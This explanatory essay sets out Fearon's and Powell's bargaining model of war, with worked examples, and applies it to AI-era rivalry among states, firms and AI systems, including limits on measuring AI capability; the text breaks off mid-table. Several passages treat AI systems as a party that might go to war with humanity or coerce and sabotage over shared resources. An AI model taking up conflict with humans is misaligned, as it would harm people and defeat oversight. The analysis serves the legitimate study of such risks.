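# Why costly conflict does not guarantee agreement: the rationalist theory of war and the division of AI-era power

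## Why should a costly war always leave room for a deal?

In political science, the bargaining model of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, usually territory, resources or power. They can agree on how to divide it, or they can fight and destroy part of what they both want. Some peaceful division should therefore leave each side with more than it can expect from a war, which makes it puzzling that rivals sometimes fight anyway.

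In 1960, Thomas Schelling described most conflicts as bargaining situations. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard modern version of this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He accepts two explanations for why rivals fight despite the costs. They have reasons to misrepresent what they privately know, and they often cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. He considers a third explanation, that some stakes cannot be divided, possible but less convincing. All three explain why rivals fail to reach a deal, so the first step is to show that a deal was available.

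Fearon leaves aside wars that come from irrational leaders, and wars that leaders start because the harm will fall on soldiers and citizens rather than on themselves. He does not think such wars are rare. Slantchev (2005) argues in *Causes of War*, a university lecture, that it still makes sense to start with rational rivals because they are best placed to avoid war. If a problem leads even them to fight, goodwill or mutual understanding will not remove it.

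### War as a costly lottery

In Fearon's example, two players may keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. The fight is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = $30 to each player. If they care only about the average result, neither should accept less than $30. Any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 gives both of them more than that. The fight's total cost of $40 equals the gap between the least a player will take ($30) and the most the other will let him have ($70).

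The general version replaces the money with a line from 0 to 1. Let x be the share of the stake that goes to side A, so that B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything; otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B. A's expected payoff from war is therefore p − c_A, and B's is 1 − p − c_B. Fearon calls this a costly lottery: each side pays for a ticket, and the ticket may win the whole prize or nothing. (Slantchev adds that the argument survives if one allows for a stalemate.)

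A prefers a deal to the lottery when x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as x being less than p + c_B. Both conditions hold whenever

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, c_A + c_B, so it cannot be empty if war costs anything. It always includes x = p, the division that gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning.

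The costs c_A and c_B are shares of the prize's value, not amounts of money or numbers of dead. A war that costs one side $2 billion has a cost of 0.2 if the prize is worth $10 billion and 0.02 if it is worth $100 billion. Fearon notes that when two states have little to gain from beating each other, c_A and c_B are large even if neither expects much damage. The bargaining range therefore narrows when the prize grows faster than the damage of fighting for it.

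The argument doesn't require the sides to be equal. In Slantchev's example, A and B dispute territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65% chance of winning a war that would cost it $2 billion, while B has a 35% chance and would face costs of $1 billion. War is worth $4.5 billion to A and $2.5 billion to B, so both expect to profit from fighting. Yet matching what they expect from war would take only $7 billion of the territory, leaving $3 billion to share. If they split that evenly, A gets $6 billion in total and B gets $4 billion.

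### Before the war and after it

Even when a deal was possible, the winner need not regret the war once it is over. In the $100 example, the winner ends up with $80, which is more than the loser would have agreed to give it in any deal.

Fearon's claim has two parts, one ex post (after the event) and one ex ante (before it). After the war, both sides would have done better to reach the same result without the costs: the winner would have $100 instead of $80, and the loser would have nothing instead of being $20 down. They could not have agreed to that result beforehand, since nobody knew who would win. But they could have agreed to a division that gave each side between $30 and $70, which each should prefer to the gamble of fighting. Such a division is possible because both sides know in advance that fighting will waste $40, which they could share by not fighting.

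This is why Fearon rejects the usual division of wars into "wanted" and "unwanted" ones. That division treats only unwanted wars as puzzling, because in a wanted war each side judged the gamble worthwhile and no settlement could have satisfied both. Fearon replies that the gamble may well have been better than giving in, but that it should be compared with the best available deal.

### The same range in terms of destruction

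Another political scientist, Robert Powell, models the costs differently in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In his model, war destroys a fraction d of the stake and the winner takes what remains. A's expected payoff from war is then p(1 − d) and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). A will refuse any share below p(1 − d). B will refuse any deal that leaves it less than (1 − p)(1 − d), so the most it will let A have is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which equals p(1 − d) + d. The deals neither side would refuse therefore give A between p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d. The width of this range is d, the fraction that war would have destroyed.

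As a running example, each side has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5), and war destroys a fifth of the stake (d = 0.2). Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

| | Fearon | Powell | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected payoff from war (also the least it will accept) | p − c_A | p(1 − d) | 0.4 |
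| B's expected payoff from war | 1 − p − c_B | (1 − p)(1 − d) | 0.4 |
| The most B will let A have | p + c_B | p(1 − d) + d | 0.6 |
| Width of the bargaining range | c_A + c_B | d | 0.2 |

Powell's terms convert to Fearon's as c_A = pd and c_B = (1 − p)d. In Powell's version only the winner bears the destruction, since the loser has no prize left to damage, so each side's expected cost is d times its chance of winning. Both costs are 0.1 in the running example, and d is 0.4 in the $100 example. Fearon's costs cannot always be converted back into Powell's terms. Slantchev's costs would need d to be about 0.31 for A and 0.29 for B, so no single d reproduces his example exactly, though the gap is small.

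Powell uses the model to show what a threatened side should do when it knows everything its rival knows. Suppose A holds only 0.3 of the stake today in the running example. A would rather fight than accept that. B can avoid war by conceding another 0.1, which leaves B with 0.6 rather than the 0.4 it expects from war. The difference is again d, and it would still be d if A had started with nothing and B had to concede 0.4. A gets only the equivalent of its war payoff, so everything saved by not fighting goes to B.

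The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to humans and AI systems in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), using the same odds and level of destruction. He mistakenly gives the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d). That is B's own payoff from war, not the share B would leave to A, and with these numbers it would shrink the range to the single point 0.4.

### What each side falls back on

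The payoffs from war are also the disagreement point, which is what each side expects to get without an agreement. In the running example, A and B each expect 0.4.

The bargaining range only shows which deals are possible. We need a further theory to predict which one the parties will choose. The most familiar comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. Here that means maximising (x − 0.4)(0.6 − x), which gives an even split. If A's chance of winning were 0.7 instead, the range would run from 0.56 to 0.76 and Nash's division would give A 0.66. A would get a larger share because it would be more likely to win a war, even if no war took place. Slantchev stresses this point that force sets the bounds of a bargain even when neither side uses it.

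A deal inside the range may be poor for the weaker side. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes a party's disagreement point, which is what it gets if there is no deal, from what it would have had if the two parties had never met. When one party can impose costs on the other, the weaker party's disagreement point may fall below that baseline. The weaker party can then accept a peaceful and efficient agreement that is better than war but leaves it worse off than if the two had never met.

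To apply the model to advanced AI, we need to specify who is bargaining, what they are bargaining over and what counts as conflict. The parties may be states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a United States whose AI systems would by default let it trample its rivals, and the risk that those rivals start a preventive war because they expect to grow relatively weaker. The parties may also be firms competing for the same chips and customers, or AI systems themselves. Goldstein imagines these systems as anything from one superintelligent agent to a swarm of copies or a corporation of different AIs, while Mohseni treats them as one population that shares a single pool of resources with humanity. The stake could be computing power, energy, land, income or control over future decisions. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, one fictional treaty under discussion caps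 one AI at 25% of the resources of space and another at 50%. Goldstein uses "conflict" to mean large-scale, sustained violence, but Mohseni points out that disagreement can be any state of affairs that follows when the parties stop cooperating. The wider sense is more useful here because the model applies to sabotage of a rival's data centre or a campaign of coercion as well as to an invasion, provided that it wastes something a deal would have saved.

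### What the result assumes

Fearon needs three assumptions, and he considers none of them especially demanding.

He assumes first that there is one true probability that A would win, and that both sides know there is one, even if their estimates of it differ. Two over-optimistic rivals can fail to see the bargaining range, but if they are rational they should still know that it exists, because their estimates cannot both be right.

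The next assumption is that neither side likes risk. Each finds half the stake for certain at least as good as an even chance of all or nothing. Peace is easier if they dislike risk. If each side values a share at its square root, a common way to represent caution, then at even odds a quarter of the stake for certain is as good as war, and the range of acceptable deals runs from 0.25 to 0.75 even when war costs nothing. Leaders who like risk can make such a deal impossible. If each values a share at its square, with even odds and a cost of 0.1 each on that scale, each will hold out for about 0.63 of the stake, and no division can give both that much. (Both calculations apply Fearon's model, but the numbers are not his.) Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps betting the regime until it is gone. He thinks leaders are generally not like that, but names Hitler as a possible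 exception. Powell does not think the assumption is needed. Two such leaders could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the cost of war, so a deal they both prefer still exists, and the difficulty is whether the loser would honour the draw.

Finally, the stake has to be divisible, so that some feasible settlement falls between the two limits. Fearon expects that when it is not, money or concessions on other issues will usually make a settlement possible.

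### Why anarchy and expected gains are not enough

Two popular explanations of war look weaker given this range of possible deals. The first is anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce the law. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it." Fearon agrees that nothing stops a state from using force. But war is costly whoever wins, and the lack of a world government does not by itself explain why two states would fight rather than accept a settlement that suits both. He raises the same objection to the second explanation, the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. The dilemma may explain an arms race, but it does not explain why the neighbours cannot reach terms.

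The second explanation is that states fight when each expects the benefits of war to exceed the costs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita gave this idea its best-known formal version. Slantchev's territory is a counterexample. A expects to gain $4.5 billion from war and B expects to gain $2.5 billion, but settling would give them another $3 billion to share. War can therefore be better than nothing for both sides and still be worse than a deal. Explanations by motive have the same problem. A speaker in a conversation on the website of IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, recalls how scholars used to trace the Second World War to Hitler's desire for territory in Eastern Europe. That desire explains why there was a dispute, but not why the states failed to settle it.

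Fearon still thinks anarchy matters when someone can identify a particular deal that one side would later gain by breaking, with no court to stop it. He also accepts a criticism of his own theory, which is that anarchy, secrets and the temptation to bluff are always present in international politics, so they cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a treaty. He replies that one has to work out exactly how each mechanism prevents a bargain before asking which circumstances trigger it.

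## Why can't rivals just tell each other what they would accept?

To find the bargaining range, both sides need to know p, c_A and c_B, and a government rarely knows all three. It knows the condition of its own army and how badly it wants the disputed territory, but it has to guess both of these for the other side. An obvious explanation for war is that at least one side guesses wrong.

Fearon thinks ignorance alone does not explain why rivals miss a deal. If each lacks information the other has, both would gain by talking. They could share what they know, find the range of deals both prefer to war, and divide what fighting would have wasted. A full explanation must also show what prevents them from doing this.

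### Who would win, and who would fight

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Such a disagreement could remove every possible deal. If both players in the $100 example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. More generally, suppose A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r. A wants more than p − c_A and B wants more than r − c_B, so a deal exists only if p + r is less than 1 + c_A + c_B. With costs of 0.1 each, no deal exists once both sides put their own chances at 60%.

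This kind of disagreement is harder to explain if leaders are rational. The economist John Harsanyi argued that two rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of its likelihood. Robert Aumann added in 1976 that two rational people cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that they cannot have common knowledge both that they are rational and that their estimates differ. A rational person treats the other's disagreement as evidence and takes it into account.

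Fearon considers three ways in which leaders might still disagree. National pride may distort their judgement, which is close to Blainey's view that mutual optimism comes from moods with no basis in fact. The course of a war may also be so hard to predict that competent analysts reach different answers from the same data, which is a forgivable failure of reasoning. Fully rational leaders can disagree only because of private information, as when one general staff knows about a weapon, a plan or an ally's promise that the other has not heard of.

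Even then the explanation is incomplete. A general with a secret should realise that the enemy has secrets too, so he should distrust his own estimate. If the two sides shared what they knew, they would reach the same estimate and see which deals it made possible.

Rivals can also agree about who would win and still fight, because one of them misjudges the other's resolve. Fearon lists wars that people have explained this way. North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend the South, and the United States then misjudged whether China would defend the North. In 1941, Japan's leaders misjudged American willingness to fight a long war in the Pacific. Resolve depends on how much a government values the stake compared with the cost of fighting for it, and outsiders cannot easily observe that. This still doesn't explain why governments don't just ask each other. In 1914, Germany could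 have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

### A better deal or a safer one

Fearon examines this with a simple game. A demands a share x of the stake, and B can either accept, which leaves it with 1 − x, or fight. Both know p, A's chance of winning a war, but only B knows its own cost of fighting, c_B. B fights when it expects more from war than from the offer, that is, when c_B is less than x − p. If A knew c_B, it would demand p + c_B, the most B would concede, and there would be no war.

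Now let p = 0.5 and c_A = 0.1, and suppose that all A knows about c_B is that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4. (The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Fearon.) A demand of 0.5 is safe, because every possible B accepts it. If A demands 0.6, any B with costs below 0.1 will fight, which is a quarter of the possible cases. A gets 0.4 on average from a war, so its expected payoff is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.55. The same calculation for other demands gives:

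| A's demand | Probability of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

A does best by demanding 0.65, which leads to war with a probability of 37.5%. If A demanded another 0.01, it would gain 0.01 in the 62.5% of cases where B accepts, for an average gain of 0.00625. But the probability of war would rise by 2.5 percentage points, and in each extra war A would get 0.4 instead of 0.65, for an average loss of 0.00625. The gain from asking for more exceeds the loss only while the demand is below 0.65.

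Fearon's general condition expresses the same balance. Let H(z) be the probability that c_B is below z, and h(z) the rate at which that probability rises. Unless A does best at one of the extremes, its best demand satisfies

h(x − p) / (1 − H(x − p)) = 1 / (x − p + c_A).

In the example both sides of this equation equal 4. For a wide range of beliefs about c_B, the condition leaves some risk of war unless A's own costs are high. (Here A would make the safe demand only if c_A were at least 0.4.)

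Powell calls this the risk-return trade-off. A side that offers its rival more makes peace more likely but keeps less for itself, and its best offer usually carries some risk of rejection. War can therefore break out even if A is neither reckless nor mistaken. Suppose B's costs turn out to be 0.05. Both sides would then prefer any division giving A between 0.4 and 0.55 to fighting. A's demand of 0.65 is above that range, but A made it knowing that B might reject it and judged the risk worth taking.

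The example also suggests why B might not reveal c_B to A. If A knew c_B, it would demand 0.5 + c_B, and B would get 0.3 on average. When A is uncertain, B gets about 0.38 on average, including the cases that end in war. A's average falls from 0.7 to 0.556, which is 0.066 more than B gains, and that difference is the average amount lost to war.

### Why an announcement changes nothing

Suppose B can make an announcement before A chooses its demand. If the announcement costs nothing and doesn't bind B, game theorists call it cheap talk. If B's war costs are 0.05, B would like A to know this, because A would then demand only 0.55 and B would have no reason to fight. But if B's war costs are 0.3, B would still like A to believe they are 0.05, because it would then keep 0.45 of the stake instead of 0.35. B has a reason to claim that war would cost it almost nothing whatever its true costs are,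 so A learns nothing from the claim and demands 0.65 as before.

Fearon proves this for announcements of any kind. If two announcements led A to make different demands, any B willing to accept the larger demand would do better to make the announcement that led to the smaller one. All the announcements B actually makes must therefore lead to the same demand. Fearon shows that A would have made this demand without any announcement, and that the risk of war is the same. His proof assumes that A does not choose its demand at random. He conjectured that the result holds without this assumption but could not prove it.

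The result depends on how the two sides bargain. In this game A makes the only demand, and if it knew B's costs it would take everything saved by avoiding war. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, studied a similar model in which both sides share those savings. In that model, even a costless demand can be informative, because a state that asks for more leads its rival to think it is more willing to fight for a better outcome. This works only if asking for a lot, even credibly, does not guarantee getting it. Fearon allows another exception when similar disputes recur often enough for a state to care about its reputation for honesty.

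### Signals that cost something

To convince a rival that it is willing to fight, a state has to do something that a less resolved state would not want to imitate. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public threats that would embarrass the government at home if it backed down. Such a signal works only if it burdens a state that would rather not fight more than a resolved one. Actions that risk war do this well because a resolved state fears war less.

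Suppose A will demand 0.65 if B stays quiet and 0.55 if B mobilises, but mobilising may itself start a war before they can settle. If B's costs of war are 0.2, it would get 0.3 from fighting, and it gains by mobilising as long as the chance of war is below about 67%. If its costs are 0.4, it would get only 0.1 from fighting, and it will not mobilise if that chance is above about 29%. If mobilising carried a 10% risk of war, B would mobilise in either case, and A could not tell which costs B faced. This example takes A's two demands as fixed and considers only what B would risk. A state may therefore knowingly run a real risk of a war it does not want, to make its rival believe that it would fight. Fearon notes that signalling can even make war more likely overall.

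States sometimes go to war to signal their resolve or strength. Some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to show other states that the United States would fight for distant interests. The Finns and the Chechens fought much larger opponents they could not expect to beat, and Fearon suggests that this could make sense for a small people who want a reputation for being hard to subdue. A rising state may likewise seek a war to show how strong it has become, because other states won't take its word for it.

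### July 1914

Russia did tell Germany that it would fight. In July 1914 German leaders secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders had already discounted such warnings. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." When the ambassador in London began reporting that Britain might join France and Russia, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg worried that the British and French might commit themselves to Russia while believing that German mobilisation was a bluff.

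Fearon argues that the Germans had good reason to discount Russia's warnings, because a Russia that meant to back down would have issued the same ones.

Bethmann also hid how firmly Germany stood behind Austria. Revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor, and he might have lost the support of the Social Democrats at home and turned British opinion against him. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. He pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference, so the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then Austria and Germany had taken steps that were hard to reverse.

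### Japan and Russia in 1904

The war of 1904 arose from a disagreement about strength. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means close to 100%, the two estimates add up to nearly 150%. By the formula above, a deal would then have been possible only if the combined costs of war came close to half the value of the stake.

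Japan offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria throughout 1903. The Tsar did not want a war in Asia, which he and his advisers considered a distraction, but he made no serious concession because he did not think Japan would dare to attack. Japan's leaders knew better. They had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that outsiders had rarely seen fight. (The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, were the main exception.)

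If Japan could have convinced the Russians of all this, it might have got its compromise. But Fearon argues that the Russians would not have believed a Japanese statement that the Japanese army was very good, and that Japan could hardly explain how it planned to win, because doing so would have helped Russia prevent it. The second obstacle is worse than ordinary bluffing because it would remain even if the Russians believed everything Japan said.

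The case fits the theory well, but Fearon doubts that it is typical. If secrets about military strength often mattered, we would expect leaders in a crisis to take an opponent's firmness as a sign that its army was stronger than they had thought. He knows of no clear example of a leader reasoning this way, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. He suggests that the difficulty of predicting how a war would go may explain more of these disagreements than secrets do.

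### Could a better procedure guarantee peace?

The 37.5% risk in the example comes from a game with one demand and one reply. Real negotiators can make counteroffers, call in a mediator or adjourn, and a different procedure might remove the risk. Banks (1990), in *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games*, studied disputes where only one side has private information. He found that, whatever the procedure, the better that side would do in a war, the better the terms it gets in a settlement and the higher the risk of war.

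Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, extended the approach to disputes where both sides have private information. They use a result from economics called the revelation principle. For any procedure and any equilibrium of it, meaning a way of playing it in which neither side could do better by acting differently, there is a simpler procedure with the same outcomes. Each side reports its private information to a referee, who applies the outcome the original procedure would have produced, and neither side gains by lying. If no honest-reporting procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, then no procedure can. Because nothing enforces a settlement, they also require that either side be able to reject it and fight, even after seeing the terms and inferring what they reveal about the other side.

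Whether peace is possible depends on what the two sides are hiding. The 1930s are an example of hidden resolve, because the British Foreign Office knew a good deal about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go. If resolve is the only secret, peace is possible because an arbitrator can offer each side a share equal to its chance of winning, which is always inside the bargaining range.

But an arbitrator can guarantee peace only by ignoring resolve. If more resolved states could expect better terms, less resolved ones would imitate them, and without some risk of war nothing would deter the pretence. Fey and Ramsay show that when either side's costs could be as low as zero, a procedure that guarantees peace must give each side an expected share equal to its chance of winning, whatever its actual costs.

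In the worked example, an arbitrator would give each side half. B's average payoff would rise from about 0.38 to 0.5, while A's would fall from 0.556 to 0.5. So a peaceful procedure exists, but if A can choose between arbitration and making its own demand, it will make the demand and risk war.

Secrets about strength are harder to deal with. Fey and Ramsay use the example of 1973, when Egypt and Syria knew that Israel would fight but did not know how well it could cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. Suppose that each of two armies is equally likely to be strong or weak. Equal armies have an even chance against each other, and a strong army beats a weak one 90% of the time. A strong side that doesn't know what it is facing expects to win with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. If war costs each side 0.1, a strong side will reject any deal worth less than 0.6 to it on average.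 A guaranteed peace cannot give weak sides less, since they would then claim to be strong. It must therefore give 0.6 to each side, and there is only 1 to share. (The numbers are again an illustration.)

This is an instance of Fey and Ramsay's theorem. Every procedure leaves some risk of war if the chances of winning that the strongest possible version of each side would expect add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war. In the example, the chances add up to 1.4 and the costs are 0.2, so the total is 0.2 too high. An outside power could close this gap with a subsidy of 0.2, and Fey and Ramsay consider subsidies of this kind. The theorem rules out a guarantee of peace, but it does not establish how likely war is, and a good procedure could still make the risk small.

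Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, finds that the punishment voters may impose on a leader who makes threats and then backs down does not affect whether peace can be guaranteed. A mediator who must always prevent war cannot let a bluffing leader fight, so every leader sends whichever message brings the best terms. Guaranteeing peace still requires a stake large enough to give both sides what each would accept at its strongest.

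### Learning about yourself

A state may also be unsure how much it would gain from winning. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study what happens when two rivals understand their own stakes better but learn nothing new about each other. In their model, the rivals make no offers and keep escalating until one concedes or a disaster outside their control happens. A side that concedes gets 1, a side that outlasts its rival gets 1 plus a private benefit, and both get nothing if disaster comes first.

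Sorokin and Winter find that when two evenly matched rivals both learn more about their own benefits, without becoming more optimistic on average, peace becomes more likely and both can expect to do better. A rival that learns it cares more than it thought will hold out longer, but one that learns it cares less will give in early, and only one side has to concede to end the crisis. Larger benefits have the opposite effect, because both sides then hold out longer.

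Their formulas allow a rough sense of scale. Suppose each side's benefit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If both know almost nothing beyond the average of 0.5, the crisis ends peacefully about 80% of the time. If each knows its own benefit exactly, the figure is about 87%. Doubling every benefit brings it back down to about 79%. (These calculations apply Sorokin and Winter's model to numbers of our own.)

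The favourable result is less secure if only one side learns. When the rivals start out equal, a small improvement on one side helps about half as much as the same improvement on both. When they are already unequal, a one-sided improvement can make disaster more likely. The model doesn't include negotiation, so it applies best to standoffs in which each side is simply waiting for the other to give in.

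### Wars that secrets do not explain

Powell accepts that private information matters, but he objects to making it the main explanation for war for two reasons. The first is that some wars go on too long. After a few years of fighting, each side has seen how well the other fights and how much it will endure, so if ignorance were the only obstacle, they should be able to settle. The 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only thirteen lasted three years or more, so most were short enough for private information to explain. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years and thirty-nine at least ten. Powell cites Fearon's own later work on civil wars, which concludes that private information may explain how some of them start but not why they continue for so long.

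Powell also objects that the standard models assume fully informed states would never fight. In these models, a threatened state that knew what its rival wanted would always concede it, as B would in the running example, so war can happen only if that state offers too little by mistake.

Powell thinks this gets the 1930s wrong, though the early part of the story fits. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in a German expansion eastwards but did not want to jump to that conclusion. Britain and France made a series of growing concessions, as a state would if it were trying to find the least its rival would accept. But after Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, the British became more confident that they knew what he wanted, and less willing to give it to him. A few days before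 the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Britain knew more about its opponent when it went to war than when it was making concessions.

Germany's uncertainty about Britain might explain how the war began. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had some reason to expect it to back down over Poland. Powell grants that the events of 1939 and the quiet months that followed can be read this way, but he finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 by doubts about British resolve. He concludes that the two governments would probably have fought even if each had known everything about the other. He explains this by the commitment problem, and he includes Czechoslovakia among the cases where a concession makes its recipient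 stronger in the next round of bargaining.

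## What do rivals hide, or not know, about each other's AI?

A state negotiating over AI has to guess a rival's capability, resolve and intentions. Capability is how powerful the rival's AI systems are, which affects who would win a conflict. Intentions are what the rival would do with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all its rivals. Similarly, a firm has to guess how good a competitor's next model is, how long the competitor will keep spending, and whether it would honour an agreement once it was ahead.

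### What outsiders can measure

One widely cited measure of AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete half the time. To estimate it, METR pays experts to attempt a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on them six times, and fits a curve to the results. Since May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

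Shorter measurements are rough too. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and the note's author could not tell whether one Claude model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a November update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

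The tests may also overstate what the models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the test results with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models complete much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. He notes that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

METR's tracker covers only public models, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable ones. A developer may have stronger unreleased models, or may release a version with some abilities switched off. An outsider who tests the released models therefore learns only a minimum for what the developer can do.

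METR got a better view of one company in 2026. From August to October it examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. An earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models, was 1.7 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

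### Secrets and shared ignorance

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic knows what that evidence is and its rivals do not, so it is private information in Fearon's sense. But METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the data, and a company cannot hide the true effect of its models if it does not know it. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

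The difference between what rivals hide and what neither side knows matters for bargaining. Suppose, for illustration, that A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and war would cost each side 0.1. A's AI gives it either a 50% or a 90% chance of winning, both equally likely. If neither side knows which is true, both put A's chance at 70%. B can then offer A 0.6, the least A will accept, and keep 0.4 instead of the 0.2 it expects from war.

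Now suppose A knows whether it is strong or weak, but B knows only that the two are equally likely. A strong A will refuse any offer below 0.8, while a weak A will accept 0.4. If B offers 0.8, it keeps 0.2 for certain. If B offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 when A is weak, but when A is strong the offer leads to war and B gets nothing. The lower offer gives B an average of 0.3, so B does better by making it, even though it leads to war half the time.

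Two sides that lack the same information can still fail to agree if they interpret the same poor evidence differently. Fearon allowed for this when he discussed how hard wars are to predict. An estimate that could be off by a factor of two leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

### Reasons to boast and reasons to hide

A state can demand more if its rivals think it is ahead in AI, so it has a reason to exaggerate its capabilities. But if it fears sabotage or attack, it has a reason to understate them. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give a Cold War example of each in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*.

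In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev later admitted he had been bluffing. The bluff convinced Americans, but it also helped produce an American force of more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

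South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme because it feared isolation or retaliation if anyone discovered it. It put secrecy ahead of speed and of any deterrent effect. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. However, a state cannot use a weapon in bargaining if no other state knows the weapon exists.

AI developers have reasons both to hide their progress and to exaggerate it. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying that the data could help other developers move faster. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a firm doing that gains from appearing to make fast progress. Rivals should therefore discount a developer's claim to be ahead, but they can't assume that a silent developer is behind.

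Proving an advantage can also mean losing it. Japan could not show Russia why it expected to win in 1904 without giving away its plans. Similarly, a firm that wants to license a new training method to a competitor may have to reveal so much to prove the method works that the competitor no longer needs the licence.

Resolve is even harder to observe, since it depends partly on what a state believes about the other two unknowns. A government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI if it expects to lose its independence, but not if it expects to lose only some exports. Vladimir Putin has said that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world", but a leader can say this whether or not he would fight over it. Specialists also disagree about how likely preventive conflict over AI is. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites Hendrycks and colleagues as rating it highly likely and Burdette and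 colleagues as rating it very unlikely.

### Could a dominant state promise to leave others alone?

A government that knew exactly how powerful American AI was would still have to guess what the United States would do with it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure such a government. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival.

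In their model, only state A will gain the advantage, and only A has a secret, which is whether it is restrained or aggressive. A restrained A gains nothing by trampling B, while an aggressive A gains V. A first sends a signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If B holds back, A acquires its advantage and decides whether to use it to trample B. Peace is worth zero to both sides, and B would lose L, which is greater than c, if it were trampled.

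B should fight if the chance of being trampled, multiplied by L, is greater than c. If L is ten times c, B should fight when that chance is above 10%. A therefore needs a signal that brings B's estimate of the chance below that threshold, and Patell and Guest consider four such signals.

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Does it reassure B? |
|---|---|---|---|
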